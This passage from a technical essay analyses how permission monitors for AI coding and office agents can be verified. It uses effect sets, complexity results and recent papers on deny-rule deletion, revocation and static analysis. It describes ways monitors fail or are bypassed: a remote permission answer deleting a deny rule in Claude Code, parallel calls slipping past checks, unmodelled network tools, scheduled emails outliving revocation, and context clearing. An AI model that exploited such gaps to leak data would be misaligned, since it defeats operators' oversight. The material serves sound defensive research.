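Closure cannot represent "deny `send_mail` after U and S". Applying it to policy (b) means dropping that condition and treating `send_mail` as always available. Policy (c), which never lets U and S occur together, loses both of its conditions in the same way. Both policies then become policy (a), whose closure is {U,S,X}, and the check rejects them. The union check, which adds up the effects of all installed tools, rejects them too. The two checks are the same whenever no tool has a positive guard.

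No other choice of positive guards would help. Policy (b) lets the agent send an email from ∅, so any model that covers what the agent can do must allow that call. If the model is order-preserving, it must also allow the email from {U,S}, which is the violation that (b) prevents. Policy (c) lets the agent open the payroll from ∅, so an order-preserving model must also allow that from {U}, and (c) doesn't block the email that follows.

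Storing the opposite fact can turn a negative guard into a positive one. The session for policy (b) could begin with two tokens, "no U yet" and "no S yet", and `send_mail` could require at least one of them, so that every guard would be positive. But `fetch_page` would have to remove the first token and `read_payroll` the second, so the model would no longer be accumulating.

Researchers who study break-ins on computer networks faced the same choice. In 2002, Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik proposed assuming that no step by the attacker spoils the conditions for another. Their analysis could then run in polynomial time, without searching the exponentially many combinations of network states. The assumption suits an intruder who breaks into one machine after another and rarely loses access to the earlier ones, but it suits an agent policy such as (b) much less, because that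 policy is meant to make the agent lose email when it gains U and S.

### The cost of negative guards, deletion and new objects

How hard it is to decide whether an agent can reach a violation depends on which of these assumptions hold:

| Possible facts | Can calls remove facts? | Guards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | No | Positive only | Linear time |
| Finite | No | Positive and negative | NP-complete |
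| Finite | Yes | Positive only | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited | No | Positive only | Undecidable |

A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are easy to check, but a fast way to find one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. With negative guards, the depth bound limits a counterexample to at most |E| + 1 calls, so a program can check it quickly by replaying it. Finding a counterexample is hard because negative guards can force the agent to choose between calls.

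Policy (c) contains such a choice. Once the agent has U it can't get S, and the reverse. A policy with many choices of this kind can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true:

- For each variable, one tool adds the effect "true" and another adds "false", and each is blocked once the other has run.
- The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one variable to have a particular value. For each clause, a tool adds the effect "satisfied" once one of those values has been chosen.
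- An egress tool becomes available when every clause is satisfied.

If the agent can also fetch pages and read the payroll, it can violate the policy exactly when the formula has a solution. So a fast general method for checking policies would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Tom Bylander found this division in automated planning in 1994. When actions never delete anything, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time if all preconditions are positive and is NP-complete if negative ones are allowed. These are worst-case results, and they matter little for small policies, because a full search can list all their states whatever the guards are.

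The last two rows of the table come from research on operating systems. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a matrix with a row for each user or process, a column for each file or other object, and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it can enter or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

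They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, and "own" rights link each cell to the next. Other rights record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position and its current state. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command adds another row. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

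The commands in this model can test that a right is present but never that it is absent, so its guards are positive. They also delete rights, because the machine has to overwrite symbols. In 1978, Harrison and Ruzzo showed that safety can remain undecidable even in systems that never delete or destroy anything. Lecture notes from Purdue University list the result, whose proof relies on Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings.

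Such a system is both accumulating and order-preserving, but its commands can keep creating objects, and every new object brings new facts, so |E| is infinite and the depth bound is useless. If commands can't create anything, the question becomes decidable again even with deletion, though Harrison and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but the best known methods may take exponential time.

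For agents, this makes the finite effect set as important as monotonicity. An agent can create any number of files, repositories or further agents. If the model had a separate effect for each file, it could grow without limit, and the search would no longer be guaranteed to end. Using a single effect S for all sensitive files keeps the model finite, but the model then cannot distinguish a harmless file from a damaging one.

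The 1976 paper also contains a mistake about monotonicity. Harrison and colleagues argued that in systems where each command performs only one operation, the shortest leak never needs a deletion, because no command tests for absence. They used this to bound the leak's length and to show that the safety problem for these systems is in NP. Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this proof relies on the false assumption that such systems are monotonic for the purpose of safety analysis.

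The argument can fail when a cell already holds the right r, one command deletes r from it, and another enters r into it. Deleting r and then entering it counts as a leak under the paper's definition, because r enters a cell that then lacks it. Without the deletion, r is already there and nothing leaks. The problem is that the definition of a leak includes a negative condition, the absence of r, even though the commands have none. A closure-based check of "no payment before approval" fails for the same reason.

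### Deleting a deny rule grants access

Policy monotonicity concerns edits to the rules. In a language with only allow rules, adding a rule can permit more calls but never fewer, and deleting a rule can only remove permissions. Deny rules reverse this, so if a file of deny rules fails to load, the agent gains access that the operator meant to withhold.

The difference affects when an operator has to verify a policy again. A policy verified as safe stays safe after any edit that only removes allowed calls in each state, because the edited policy allows no new sessions. With allow rules alone, the operator can delete rules freely and needs to repeat the check only after adding one. If the policy also has deny rules, the operator also needs to repeat the check after deleting a deny rule. For example, deleting the deny rule in policy (b) turns it back into policy (a).

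Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, did not account for this. Claude Code lets plugins and remote services answer permission prompts for the operator. An answer can also edit the policy, so that "always allow this" saves a rule for next time. The software checked edits that added or replaced allow rules, but not edits that deleted deny rules.

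A remote service could therefore approve an unrelated command and, in the same answer, delete the rule that protected a project's secrets. In tests with two Claude models choosing the calls, the agent read the protected file in all 24 runs when the answer included the deletion, and in none of the 24 runs when it contained only the approval.

The kind of edit is a poor guide to its effect. The researchers tried nine edits, which added, deleted or replaced rules that allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Only deleting a deny rule and replacing the list of deny rules reduced the set of calls that the permission check denied. Claude Code's validator labelled the replacement "restrictive", although replacing the list removes every deny rule that isn't on the new one.

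Adding an allow rule was harmless to the permission check, where deny rules always override allow rules. It could still loosen the agent's sandbox, a separate barrier around the commands the agent runs. The sandbox uses some allow rules as a list of places a command may reach, so each new entry lets commands reach more.

Fei and colleagues proved a limit on which policy edits a program can safely accept from others. A program that doesn't record who wrote each rule has to treat every rule as the operator's, so it can accept an edit only if everything currently denied stays denied. A program that records authors can let each party remove its own restrictions, as long as it checks each author's rules separately.

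If a party may unblock a call whenever its own rules are the only ones denying that call at that moment, a plugin could remove an operator's restriction in three edits. It could add a copy of the operator's deny rule, delete the original, and then delete its own copy. The first two edits don't change which calls the policy denies, and the third removes only a rule that the plugin wrote.

Whether an operator's restrictions hold also depends on how the program resolves conflicts between rules. In the coding agent opencode, the last matching rule wins, and the program places saved approvals after the operator's rules. A user who answers "always" to a harmless `rm` command, which deletes a file, can therefore override an earlier ban on deleting whole folders. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, handles its extensions more safely by ignoring any allow rules they contribute, so an extension can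 only tighten the policy. Across thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems, the researchers' theorems correctly predicted which ones preserve the operator's restrictions.

Fei and colleagues credit Michael Tschantz and Shriram Krishnamurthi with observing earlier that access-control languages with deny rules lack policy monotonicity. Some credential-management languages, such as PolicyMaker and RT, are designed to be monotone in this sense, so if a credential fails to arrive, the only possible effect is a refusal.

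Most operators would find it hard to give up deny rules, since "everything except the payroll" is much easier to write than a complete list of what is allowed. The alternative is to include the edits in the model. Suppose answering a prompt can delete the deny rule in policy (b). The model then needs another tool, `edit_policy`, with an effect R for "rule removed". The guard on `send_mail` becomes "U and S have not both occurred, or R has occurred".

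Effects still only accumulate, so the depth bound applies. With U, S and R stored, a shortest counterexample has at most four calls, and the search finds one of that length: `edit_policy`, `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail`. A search that treated the rules as fixed would have found no counterexample.

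## When a "safe" verdict from an over-approximation can be trusted

The search for violations works on effect sets, which leave out the emails, files and model outputs that make up a real session. A "safe" verdict is useful only if it also holds for real sessions. The theory that explains when it does comes from *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977), which describes program analysis as running a simplified version of a program in place of the real one.

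The signs alone show that −37 × 52 is negative, because a negative number times a positive one is always negative. But they don't determine whether −37 + 52 is negative, zero or positive, so a calculator that tracked only signs would have to allow all three, including two that are wrong. This answer is an over-approximation because it includes everything that can happen, and possibly some things that can't.

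### From effect sets to real sessions

Let c be the complete situation at a given point in a session, including the text the model has read, the contents of every file and mailbox, and the monitor's records. Let α(c) be the set of effects that have occurred by then. The state {U,S} stands for every session in which the agent has read untrusted input and sensitive data but sent nothing. It covers both a session in which the agent fetched one recipe and opened the payroll and one in which it read four hundred emails.

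The model is sound if every real step has a matching step in the model. Whenever the monitor allows a call to tool t in situation c and the session moves to c′, the model must also allow t in α(c) and have a step from α(c) to α(c′). If the real call is a violation, the matching step must be a violation too.

Induction extends this condition from single steps to whole sessions. A session starts in a situation c₀ with no effects, so α(c₀) = ∅, the state where the search starts. Suppose the search has reached α(cₖ), the state that matches the session after k calls. The next real call has a matching step from α(cₖ) to α(cₖ₊₁), and the search follows every step, so it also reaches α(cₖ₊₁). The search therefore reaches a matching state for every point of every real session, however long. It would find any session's violation in the matching state, so if it finds none, no session contains one.

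A violation found in the model may be a false alarm, because the model may include steps that no real session can take. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an analysis sound if none of its conclusions is wrong about the real program, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the property. He counts debugging and bounded model checking as unsound because both skip some executions. That criticism doesn't apply to a search of all sequences of up to |E| + 1 calls in an accumulating model. The search still establishes a result only about the model, and Cousot warns that a checker's correct result about its model can be wrong about the system.

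### What the verdict assumes

The search can't detect differences between the model and the real system, so the operator has to rule them out by other means.

Every effect has to pass through the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation. A chat window that loads images automatically can send data out without a tool call, and a user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat brings in U without one. The operator can model such events as extra tools that are always available. For example, `paste_text` could have the effects U and S.

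Mediation can also fail because of timing, since many agents can propose several calls at once. Under policy (c), which never lets U and S occur together, an agent might propose `fetch_page` and `read_payroll` simultaneously. If the monitor checks both calls before recording either, both pass because the state is still ∅, and the session ends up in {U,S}, which the search had found unreachable. A monitor for policy (c) can avoid this by recording each call's effects before it checks the next call. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves a safety theorem for agents that set their own subgoals, assuming that authorization changes and effects happen in a single atomic order and that the effect the monitor checks is the one that occurs. The paper notes that the proof doesn't show that any particular implementation meets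 these assumptions.

The model must also include every effect that each tool can have. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect abstraction as sound if the effects of every possible run of a program lie within the predicted set. The paper shows that the probability of an agent exceeding its authority is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the prediction misses an effect, that something bypasses the monitor, and that someone tampers with the policy undetected. This bound doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

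How often a monitor's predictions miss effects depends heavily on how it makes them. Qin and colleagues tested several monitors against 32 attacks. A blocklist based on names and stated intentions wrongly allowed 75% of them, while a monitor that followed what each program opened as it ran allowed none. Qin and colleagues leave open how to build a sound abstraction for shell commands and generated scripts.

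Finally, the tool list has to be complete. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, construct a case where it isn't. A coding agent may read a repository, edit its source code and run tests, but has no network tool. The software around the agent then reloads its configuration and adds a network service without notifying the monitor. When the agent runs the tests with their output directed to the new server, the monitor treats this as an ordinary test run and allows it, so data leaks. The agent can do this repeatedly, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly every time.

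Zhang and Zhang call the missing condition closure soundness. Let 𝒜(S, L) be all the effects the agent can bring about by chaining actions permitted under a grant L, starting from the true state S of the system. (S here is a whole system state, not the effect of reading sensitive data.) The monitor has only a partial view Ŝ, from which it computes an estimate 𝒜#(Ŝ, L). Before it allows any action, the following must hold:

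𝒜(S, L) ⊆ 𝒜#(Ŝ, L).

The monitor can use an estimate of the true state, since exact knowledge would be unrealistic, but the estimate must include everything the agent can do. If the monitor also checks that this estimate lies within what the user granted, each action it allows stays within the grant. Zhang and Zhang extend this to whole sessions by induction on the number of allowed actions. Their theorem also requires complete mediation, a monitor that the agent can't modify, and a rule that sub-agents never receive more authority than the agent that created them.

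The monitor should therefore refuse any tool the search didn't cover until the operator adds it and reruns the search. Even an unchanged list can become outdated, because the remote service behind a tool may change while the tool keeps its name. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often real products miss such changes.

### Why a perfect checker is impossible

*SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in agents (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), proves that no program can catch every violation in every agent and also never raise a false alarm. In the theorem, a violation is any sequence of actions the agent could generate, on some input, that breaks a fixed set of permissions.

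Suppose a perfect verifier V existed. For any Turing machine M and input w, we could instruct an agent to ignore all outside messages, simulate M on w, and delete the root directory if and only if M halts. V would classify this agent as unsafe if M halts and safe if M runs forever, so it would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so V can't exist.

Shi and colleagues make a similar argument about checks that consider context. A perfect filter for prompt injection would have to decide whether an input changes what the agent is meant to do. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, rules out an algorithm that always answers such questions correctly. They conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

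That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out a checker that sometimes rejects a safe agent. As Cousot explains, an automatic tool for a question like this must sometimes fail to finish, miss an error or raise a false alarm. Tools that always finish and never miss an error are hard to build, but they exist. The effect-set search is one of them as long as its assumptions hold, but it sometimes raises false alarms.

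The theorem is also about what an agent will try to do, whereas the search checks what the policy allows. Suppose the agent that simulates M runs behind a monitor that blocks deletion of the root directory in every state. It may be impossible to work out whether the agent will ever propose the deletion, but the monitor will block it if it does. If the policy allows the deletion, the search reports it as reachable, even if M runs forever and the agent never proposes it.

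The undecidability result of Harrison and colleagues has a different cause, the unlimited creation of new objects, which a finite effect set excludes.

### Adding effects can hide a leak

With some policies, assigning a tool every effect it might have makes the verdict wrong. An operator who isn't sure what the tool does may want to do this as a precaution.

Suppose the assistant has only `read_inbox` and `send_mail`. The inbox always contains private correspondence, so reading it always adds S. Reading it adds U only if someone outside the company has written. The policy denies `send_mail` after U. The operator wants no private mail to leave, so they use the stricter definition, under which any egress after S is a violation.

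The verifier gives `read_inbox` the worst-case effect set, {U,S}. From ∅, the agent can send an email, which is harmless, or read the inbox, which leads to {U,S}. The policy denies email at {U,S}, so the search finds no violation, and the verifier reports that private mail can't leave.

The monitor, however, labels only the content it observes. If the inbox contains only messages from colleagues, the monitor records S but not U. The session is then in state {S}, which the search never visited. The policy allows `send_mail` in that state, so the agent can send out the private correspondence.

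Under this policy, the monitor blocks the email because of U. The verifier added U after every read, which seemed pessimistic but amounted to assuming that the monitor would always block the email.

A simplification is sound if it only adds behaviours, meaning sequences of calls. Adding an effect to the state can make a positive guard true but never false, so it only adds behaviours when all guards are positive. But it can make a negative guard false, which removes behaviours. An added effect can also hide a violation, depending on how violations are defined. If paying without approval is a violation, a verifier that assumes every request for approval succeeds will miss a payment made after a refusal.

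The verifier computed {U,S} as an upper limit on the session's effects, but wrongly evaluated the guard as if the session had exactly these effects. This is harmless for positive guards, because a positive guard that is true for a smaller set is also true for the upper limit. "Deny after U" is false for {U,S} but true for {S}, which lies within the limit. A verifier that uses upper limits consistently has to treat a guard as true if it is true for at least one set within the limit. "Deny after U" would then never block anything, because ∅ lies within every limit. The check would become the same as the closure computation and produce the same false alarms.

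The repair is to give each tool two sets. Its must-effects are those that a call always has, and its may-effects are those that a call can have. The search then branches. Instead of adding one fixed set, it creates a successor state

s ∪ A for every set A with must(t) ⊆ A ⊆ may(t).

For `read_inbox`, must = {S} and may = {U,S}, so the search visits both {S} and {U,S}. The policy allows `send_mail` in {S}, so the search returns the trace `read_inbox`, `send_mail`. The induction works again because the effects of any real call form one of the sets A. A call that fails without any effect needs no branch, because it leaves the state unchanged. A tool counts as egress if X is among its may-effects.

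Using only the must-effects would fail in the opposite way. The table compares three versions of the verifier on two policies, both of which are in fact unsafe:

| How the verifier treats `read_inbox` | Email denied after U; any email after S is a violation | Email always allowed; an email after both U and S is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds U and S | Misses the leak | Finds the leak |
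| Adds only S | Finds the leak | Misses the leak |
| Branches over {S} and {U,S} | Finds the leak | Finds the leak |

Checking only the smallest and largest possible outcomes is not always enough. If an inbox might contain private mail, outside mail, both or neither, a search that tried only ∅ and {U,S} would miss {U} and {S}. A tool with k uncertain effects has 2ᵏ possible outcomes in each state, but trying them all doesn't raise the limit of 2^|E| on the number of states. If all the guards and the violation test are positive, checking only the largest outcome is enough.

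An operator who is unsure whether a tool has an effect should take that effect out of the must-set and put it in the may-set, because both changes only add branches. An unknown tool should have no must-effects and every possible may-effect. Bernstein's default gives an undeclared tool all three capabilities, which is safe for its union check because that check has no negative guards. In a search with negative guards, the same default could hide a leak if the verifier treated the three capabilities as certain.

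The operator could instead change the monitor so that it records U on every inbox read, whatever the messages contain. The monitor's record would then never be {S}, and the original verdict would be correct. The assistant could no longer send email after reading an inbox with only internal mail, but the operator would no longer depend on the monitor's labelling.

That dependence matters because branching assumes the labels are right. Suppose policy (b) is in force and the monitor misclassifies a hostile message as internal. The monitor records {S}, although the true state is {U,S}, and lets the agent send an email that completes the trifecta. The search would have approved this policy, because an email sent in state {S} is harmless under the trifecta definition.

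In abstract interpretation, merging several possible states into one can lose information. Cousot describes a remedy called disjunctive completion, which keeps the alternatives separate.

Zhu and Wang over-approximate the set of possible action sequences, and adding sequences to this set can only add behaviours. They prove that if a set containing all the real sequences passes the safety check, any smaller set that still contains them all passes too. A more precise model therefore can't turn a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one. They exclude policy rules that depend on this set non-monotonically, for which a larger set might pass and a smaller one fail. If their checker finds a problem that may exist only in the approximation, it returns "Indeterminate" and blocks the action.

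### Where the effect sets come from

The simplest source of information about a tool's effects is its author. Doshi and colleagues consider MCP's optional hints too limited to support guarantees. They propose requiring every server to state what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. Authors could answer "unsure", in which case the system might ask the user for confirmation. The search could treat "unsure" as a may-effect but not a must-effect.

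Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust their own developers' declarations, but would need trusted vendors or certification for other tools. Even an honest developer may not know what to declare. For example, whether a tool that reads a company wiki has U depends on who can edit the wiki, which each customer decides.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find effects that a skill's author didn't declare. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes it for the scripts in agent skills. The analyser records the effects of each operation in a script. Opening a file for writing has a file-write effect, with a summary of the possible paths, and a web request has an egress effect, with a summary of the possible hosts. When the script contains a loop, the analyser widens its summaries until they stop changing. If the script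 uses `eval`, a command that runs text as code, or starts another program that the analyser hasn't examined, the analyser assumes the script can have every effect. The skill passes if its declared capabilities cover all the resulting effects.

This produces may-effects. To find must-effects, an analyser would have to keep only the effects that occur on every path through the code. An operator who lacks that information can leave the must-set empty, but this will cause more false alarms.

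Analysing a skill's scripts doesn't limit which calls the model makes, so Metere adds a dispatcher that rejects any call outside the skill's declared capabilities. The dispatcher can't check what a script does once it is running, so the script analysis is still needed. A third layer searches for sequences of calls in which something changes without an approved entry in the audit log. The published program tries every sequence up to a chosen length, or about 214 million sequences for ten capabilities and a limit of eight calls.

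Metere's soundness theorem assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but the published program relies on pattern matching. It recognises `eval` and several similar constructs, but it can catch only what its author anticipated. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, acknowledge that their pattern-based analyser can miss disguised or indirect calls and flag harmless code.

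Huang and colleagues tested their analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. It flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, which it can't yet analyse and which received a risk score of 0.0. An operator who took that score to mean "no effects" would be treating unanalysed code as harmless. An analyser should assign every possible effect, as a may-effect, to code it can't analyse.

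The analyser detected risky capabilities in 367 (74.7%) of 491 attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. The other 124 contained no explicit sign of a capability in their metadata, so an operator who relied on descriptions would have had no evidence of the risk.

Huang and colleagues then ran the same nine servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment, sent them hostile inputs, and recorded file access, network connections and commands. This test flagged all nine, but the collection contained no harmless servers, so it could not measure false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The score may mostly reflect behaviour they shared.

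A test run shows only what a tool did with the inputs it received, so it can add effects to a may-set but can't prove the set complete. Test runs are more useful for exposing false declarations, for example when a tool declared as offline opens a network connection.

General-purpose analysers have trouble with MCP servers because they often can't tell where a tool's code begins. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined 200 servers and found that only 84 declared their tools in the most direct way, while the others used various registration and routing schemes. The paper's analyser, MCP-BiFlow, recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing calls to it. It then traces data from the caller's arguments to sensitive operations, and from outside content or internal data to the tool's output.

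Tracing what reaches a tool's output helps determine whether it has U or S. Hou and colleagues describe a known flaw in a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The server returns the programs' logs to the model, and text in a log can influence the model's next tool call. An operator might give a log reader only S because logs are internal, but the tool also needs U if outsiders can get text into the logs.

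MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities, far more than general analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep. Across 15,452 server repositories, it reported 549 groups of suspected problems, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. This is a good result for a bug finder, but the two missed vulnerabilities mean that a set of effects computed this way may be incomplete.

Type systems can give firmer guarantees if the code is in a suitable language. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short Scala programs, which a compiler checks before they run. A program can affect the outside world only through capabilities, values such as a file handle or a network connection. The type of each function lists the capabilities it might use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file f has the type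 `String ->{f} Unit`. The set {f} is an over-approximation because the function may not use f on every run.

Secret data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions with an empty capability set. The agent can compare or summarise secret documents inside the wrapper, but the compiler rejects any function that would also write them to a file. Effect sets can't distinguish these cases, because they record that the agent read something secret but not what it did with the data.

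Odersky and colleagues rely on conditions much like those for effect sets. Programs must not be able to forge capabilities or hide them from the type system, so the compiler forbids features such as unchecked type conversions. Capabilities must also control every effect that matters for safety, except those the system contains while the program runs. The guarantee depends on the compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the program and any local model that processes secrets. It also depends on library authors, who can mark a module as safe without a proof from the compiler. That is a lot to trust, but the operator can examine these shared components once instead of examining every program the agent writes. In the researchers' tests, agents wrote code in this form with no significant loss of task performance.

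### Limiting effects does not fully limit information

Even complete effect sets don't show what information a call carries, a limit that Zhang and Zhang point out in their own theorem. An agent may read a secret under one grant and send a message under another. The user permitted both actions, yet the message may contain the secret. A limit on effects is therefore weaker than non-interference, the property that changing a secret doesn't change anything an outsider can observe.

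Qin and colleagues reach the same limit in a different way. Their monitor compares effects with a ceiling, the set of everything the operator has authorised. If the ceiling includes both reading secrets and sending data, it also includes their union, so the comparison can never rule out the combination. They add a separate interaction effect for secret data that flows to the network. The operator can leave this effect out of the ceiling and still allow the agent to read secrets and send unrelated data.

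The effect-set search uses the order of calls for this purpose. Under the stricter definition, it treats every egress after S as if it carried the secret. This catches every message that does carry the secret, but it also flags messages that don't, such as an email about lunch.

Even under the stricter definition, a "safe" verdict doesn't establish non-interference, because a secret can leave through something the model doesn't count as egress. Metere gives the example of the agent's ordinary replies, which can reveal sensitive information without using any declared capability. If those replies go to customers, the operator should model replying as a tool with effect X.

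## Revoked permissions and cleared labels

The sessions modelled so far only gain effects, but real sessions can also lose permissions and labels. A permission can expire, an administrator can withdraw it, or a system such as AgentCap can revoke it when it rates the agent as less trustworthy. A monitor can also drop the labels that record a session's contact with sensitive data or untrusted input, for example when the agent clears its context (the text the model reads on each pass).

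These removals have opposite consequences for a verifier that leaves them out. Revoking a permission takes calls away, so a model without revocation includes calls that can't happen, and at worst it raises false alarms. Clearing a label gives calls back. A model that leaves this out can miss real calls and wrongly report "safe". (Deleting a deny rule also gives calls back, but it does so by editing the policy.)

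### Ignoring revocation causes false alarms

Suppose the office assistant has every tool except `read_inbox`, and opening the payroll permanently revokes `send_mail`. The assistant can send email only before it opens the payroll, when it has nothing to leak. A search that ignores the revocation treats this as policy (a), which allows everything, and returns the trace `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail`. This is a false alarm because the monitor would block the last call.

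The operator can remove the false alarm by storing the revocation as an effect. `read_payroll` then also adds R, for "email revoked", and the guard on `send_mail` requires R to be absent. Since R is never removed, effects still only accumulate and the depth bound still holds. This works only for permanent revocations.

### Why revocation takes time

Storing R also assumes that revocation takes effect at once. Suppose the agent can schedule an email whose attachment the mail system collects at the time of sending. The agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and schedules `report.txt` for five o'clock. It then opens the payroll, which revokes `send_mail`, and saves the salaries in `report.txt`. At five o'clock the mail system sends the file, because it accepted the job while the permission was valid. The search with R finds no violation. The cruder search that ignores revocation still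 reports one, this time correctly.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual ways of stopping an agent leave work running. Cancelling a task only requests that it stop, and an acknowledgement doesn't show that it has. Revoking a login token blocks that token, but not the jobs a service has already accepted or other credentials derived from it. Ending the agent's process leaves its remote tasks, timers and queued messages in place. Even checking every queue can miss work, because one service may report an empty queue just before it sends a message, and the receiving service may report an empty queue just before that message arrives.

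The protocol has two parts. A "cut" in a central ledger retires the original authorization, so nobody can issue or delegate anything new under it. Each service that carries out effects then installs a "fence" and from then on rejects any request that depends on the retired authorization. Between the cut and the fence, a service may still accept such requests, but it has to account for each one. Shared work that a different, current authorization also covers can continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to that authorization.

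To test which part matters, Zhu and Wang had a separate worker process schedule an effect before they intervened. They then sent a cancellation, waited for the acknowledgement and let the worker attempt the effect. The effect went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with a cut but no fence. The service rejected the effect in both runs with a cut and a fence, and in two further runs with a restart and with a second process holding outdated records. The service was a local simulation, so the tests show what a fence does, but not whether any real mail or cloud provider offers one.

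A verifier should therefore keep a revoked tool available in its model until every service that could carry out the tool's effects has confirmed a fence. If a service can't confirm one, the verifier has to ignore the revocation and accept the false alarms. Zhu and Wang apply the same caution to shutdowns. Missing evidence gives the verdict "Indeterminate", and a timeout can't change that verdict to success.

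A service may later run jobs it accepted before the fence without another check, so these jobs need separate treatment. For the scheduled email, the model needs an effect J for "job pending" and a tool `run_job`, which has effect X and is available once J is present. The search then finds the sequence `fetch_page`, `schedule_mail`, `read_payroll`, `run_job`. An operator who switches email off and then opens the payroll, as in Meta's one-way switch, should also wait for the fence and the pending jobs between the two steps.

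### When revocation opens access: role administration

An analysis that ignores revocation can miss a violation if some rule requires a permission to be absent. Researchers studied this case long before AI agents, in systems that manage employees' access. Under role-based access control, permissions belong to roles such as "cashier", and each employee holds some roles. Administrative role-based access control (ARBAC) adds rules that specify which administrators can assign or revoke each role, and under what preconditions.

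*Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes a bank where nobody may be both a cashier and a loan officer. One administrator removes Carl from the cashier role, a second makes him an ordinary employee, and a third makes him a loan officer. A checker that ignored revocation would conclude that Carl could never become a loan officer, because it would treat him as a cashier forever.

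The standard question, role reachability, is whether a user can ever obtain a given role. It closely resembles the search over effect sets, with roles corresponding to effects and role assignments to guarded tool calls. Jha and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on whether administrators can revoke roles and whether the policy contains negative conditions. A negative condition is either a precondition that the user lacks some role or a ban on holding certain roles together.

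| Negative conditions | Revocation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes | No | NP-complete |
| No | Yes or no | Linear time |

*Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, 2011) also proves that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. If roles have no preconditions, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, even with revocation and bans on combinations of roles. Jha and colleagues place Oracle's database in this class.

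As with effect sets, the depth bound holds without revocation but fails when a policy combines revocation with negative conditions. Without negative conditions, revocation never helps anyone gain a role, so a checker can ignore it and still get the exact answer.

This last result is compatible with that of Harrison and colleagues, whose finite systems are PSPACE-complete even though their commands never test for absence. The two models handle revocation differently. One of Harrison's commands can delete a right and enter another in the same step, so a user who wants the new right has to lose the old one. In ARBAC, revocation is a separate action that an attacker can leave out. The payroll example is closer to Harrison's systems, because every call to `read_payroll` takes email away. With positive guards, ignoring a forced revocation is still safe, but it can cause false alarms, which ignoring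 ARBAC's optional revocations never does.

To speed up their checks, Jha and colleagues first discard rules that can never apply or that don't affect the role being checked. For a randomly generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, this left 20 rules, and two tools each finished in under a second. Without this step, the tools could not solve the policy within 30 minutes. The same pruning would suit an agent with many tools, since most of its guards probably don't affect whether it can combine U and S.

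Later researchers gave up exactness for speed. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato built a tool, VAC, for organisations that any number of people can join, and described it in *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*. Users with the same roles are interchangeable under an ARBAC policy, so VAC counts how many users hold a combination of roles instead of following individuals. Fifty roles have 2^50 combinations, so VAC tracks only some of them, such as those mentioned in the policy's rules, and records each count as a range. Because VAC over-approximates what users can reach, it can prove that nobody can reach a role, but when it finds a possible route, the result is inconclusive.

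Other tools under-approximate instead, so they are good at finding errors but can't prove a policy safe. In *Efficient security analysis of Administrative Access Control Policies*, Steffinlongo develops both kinds of analysis for policies based on users' attributes. The precise analysis searches only up to a bound and can confirm a real route, while the over-approximating one can prove that no route exists, but for some policies neither will give a definite answer.

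### Clearing a label can hide a leak

An operator declassifies data by removing its sensitivity label, for example after someone deletes the names from a report. Endorsing data means removing its untrusted label, for example after someone checks a web page. Labels may also disappear as a side effect when the agent's software compacts a long context into a short summary or starts a sub-agent with an empty record.

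If clearing erases everything, the session returns to ∅, where the search started, so the search has already covered whatever can follow. The danger is that some text may survive the clearing.

Suppose the assistant works under policy (b), which denies email once U and S have both occurred, and has no inbox tool. It also has `save_note` and `read_note`, which write and read a private notes file. The operator gives both tools an empty effect set, since the notes are the agent's own. A further tool, `clear_context`, empties the context and resets the monitor's record to ∅. The agent can then do the following:

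| Step | Monitor's record after the step | Effects of the text in the context |
|---|---|---|
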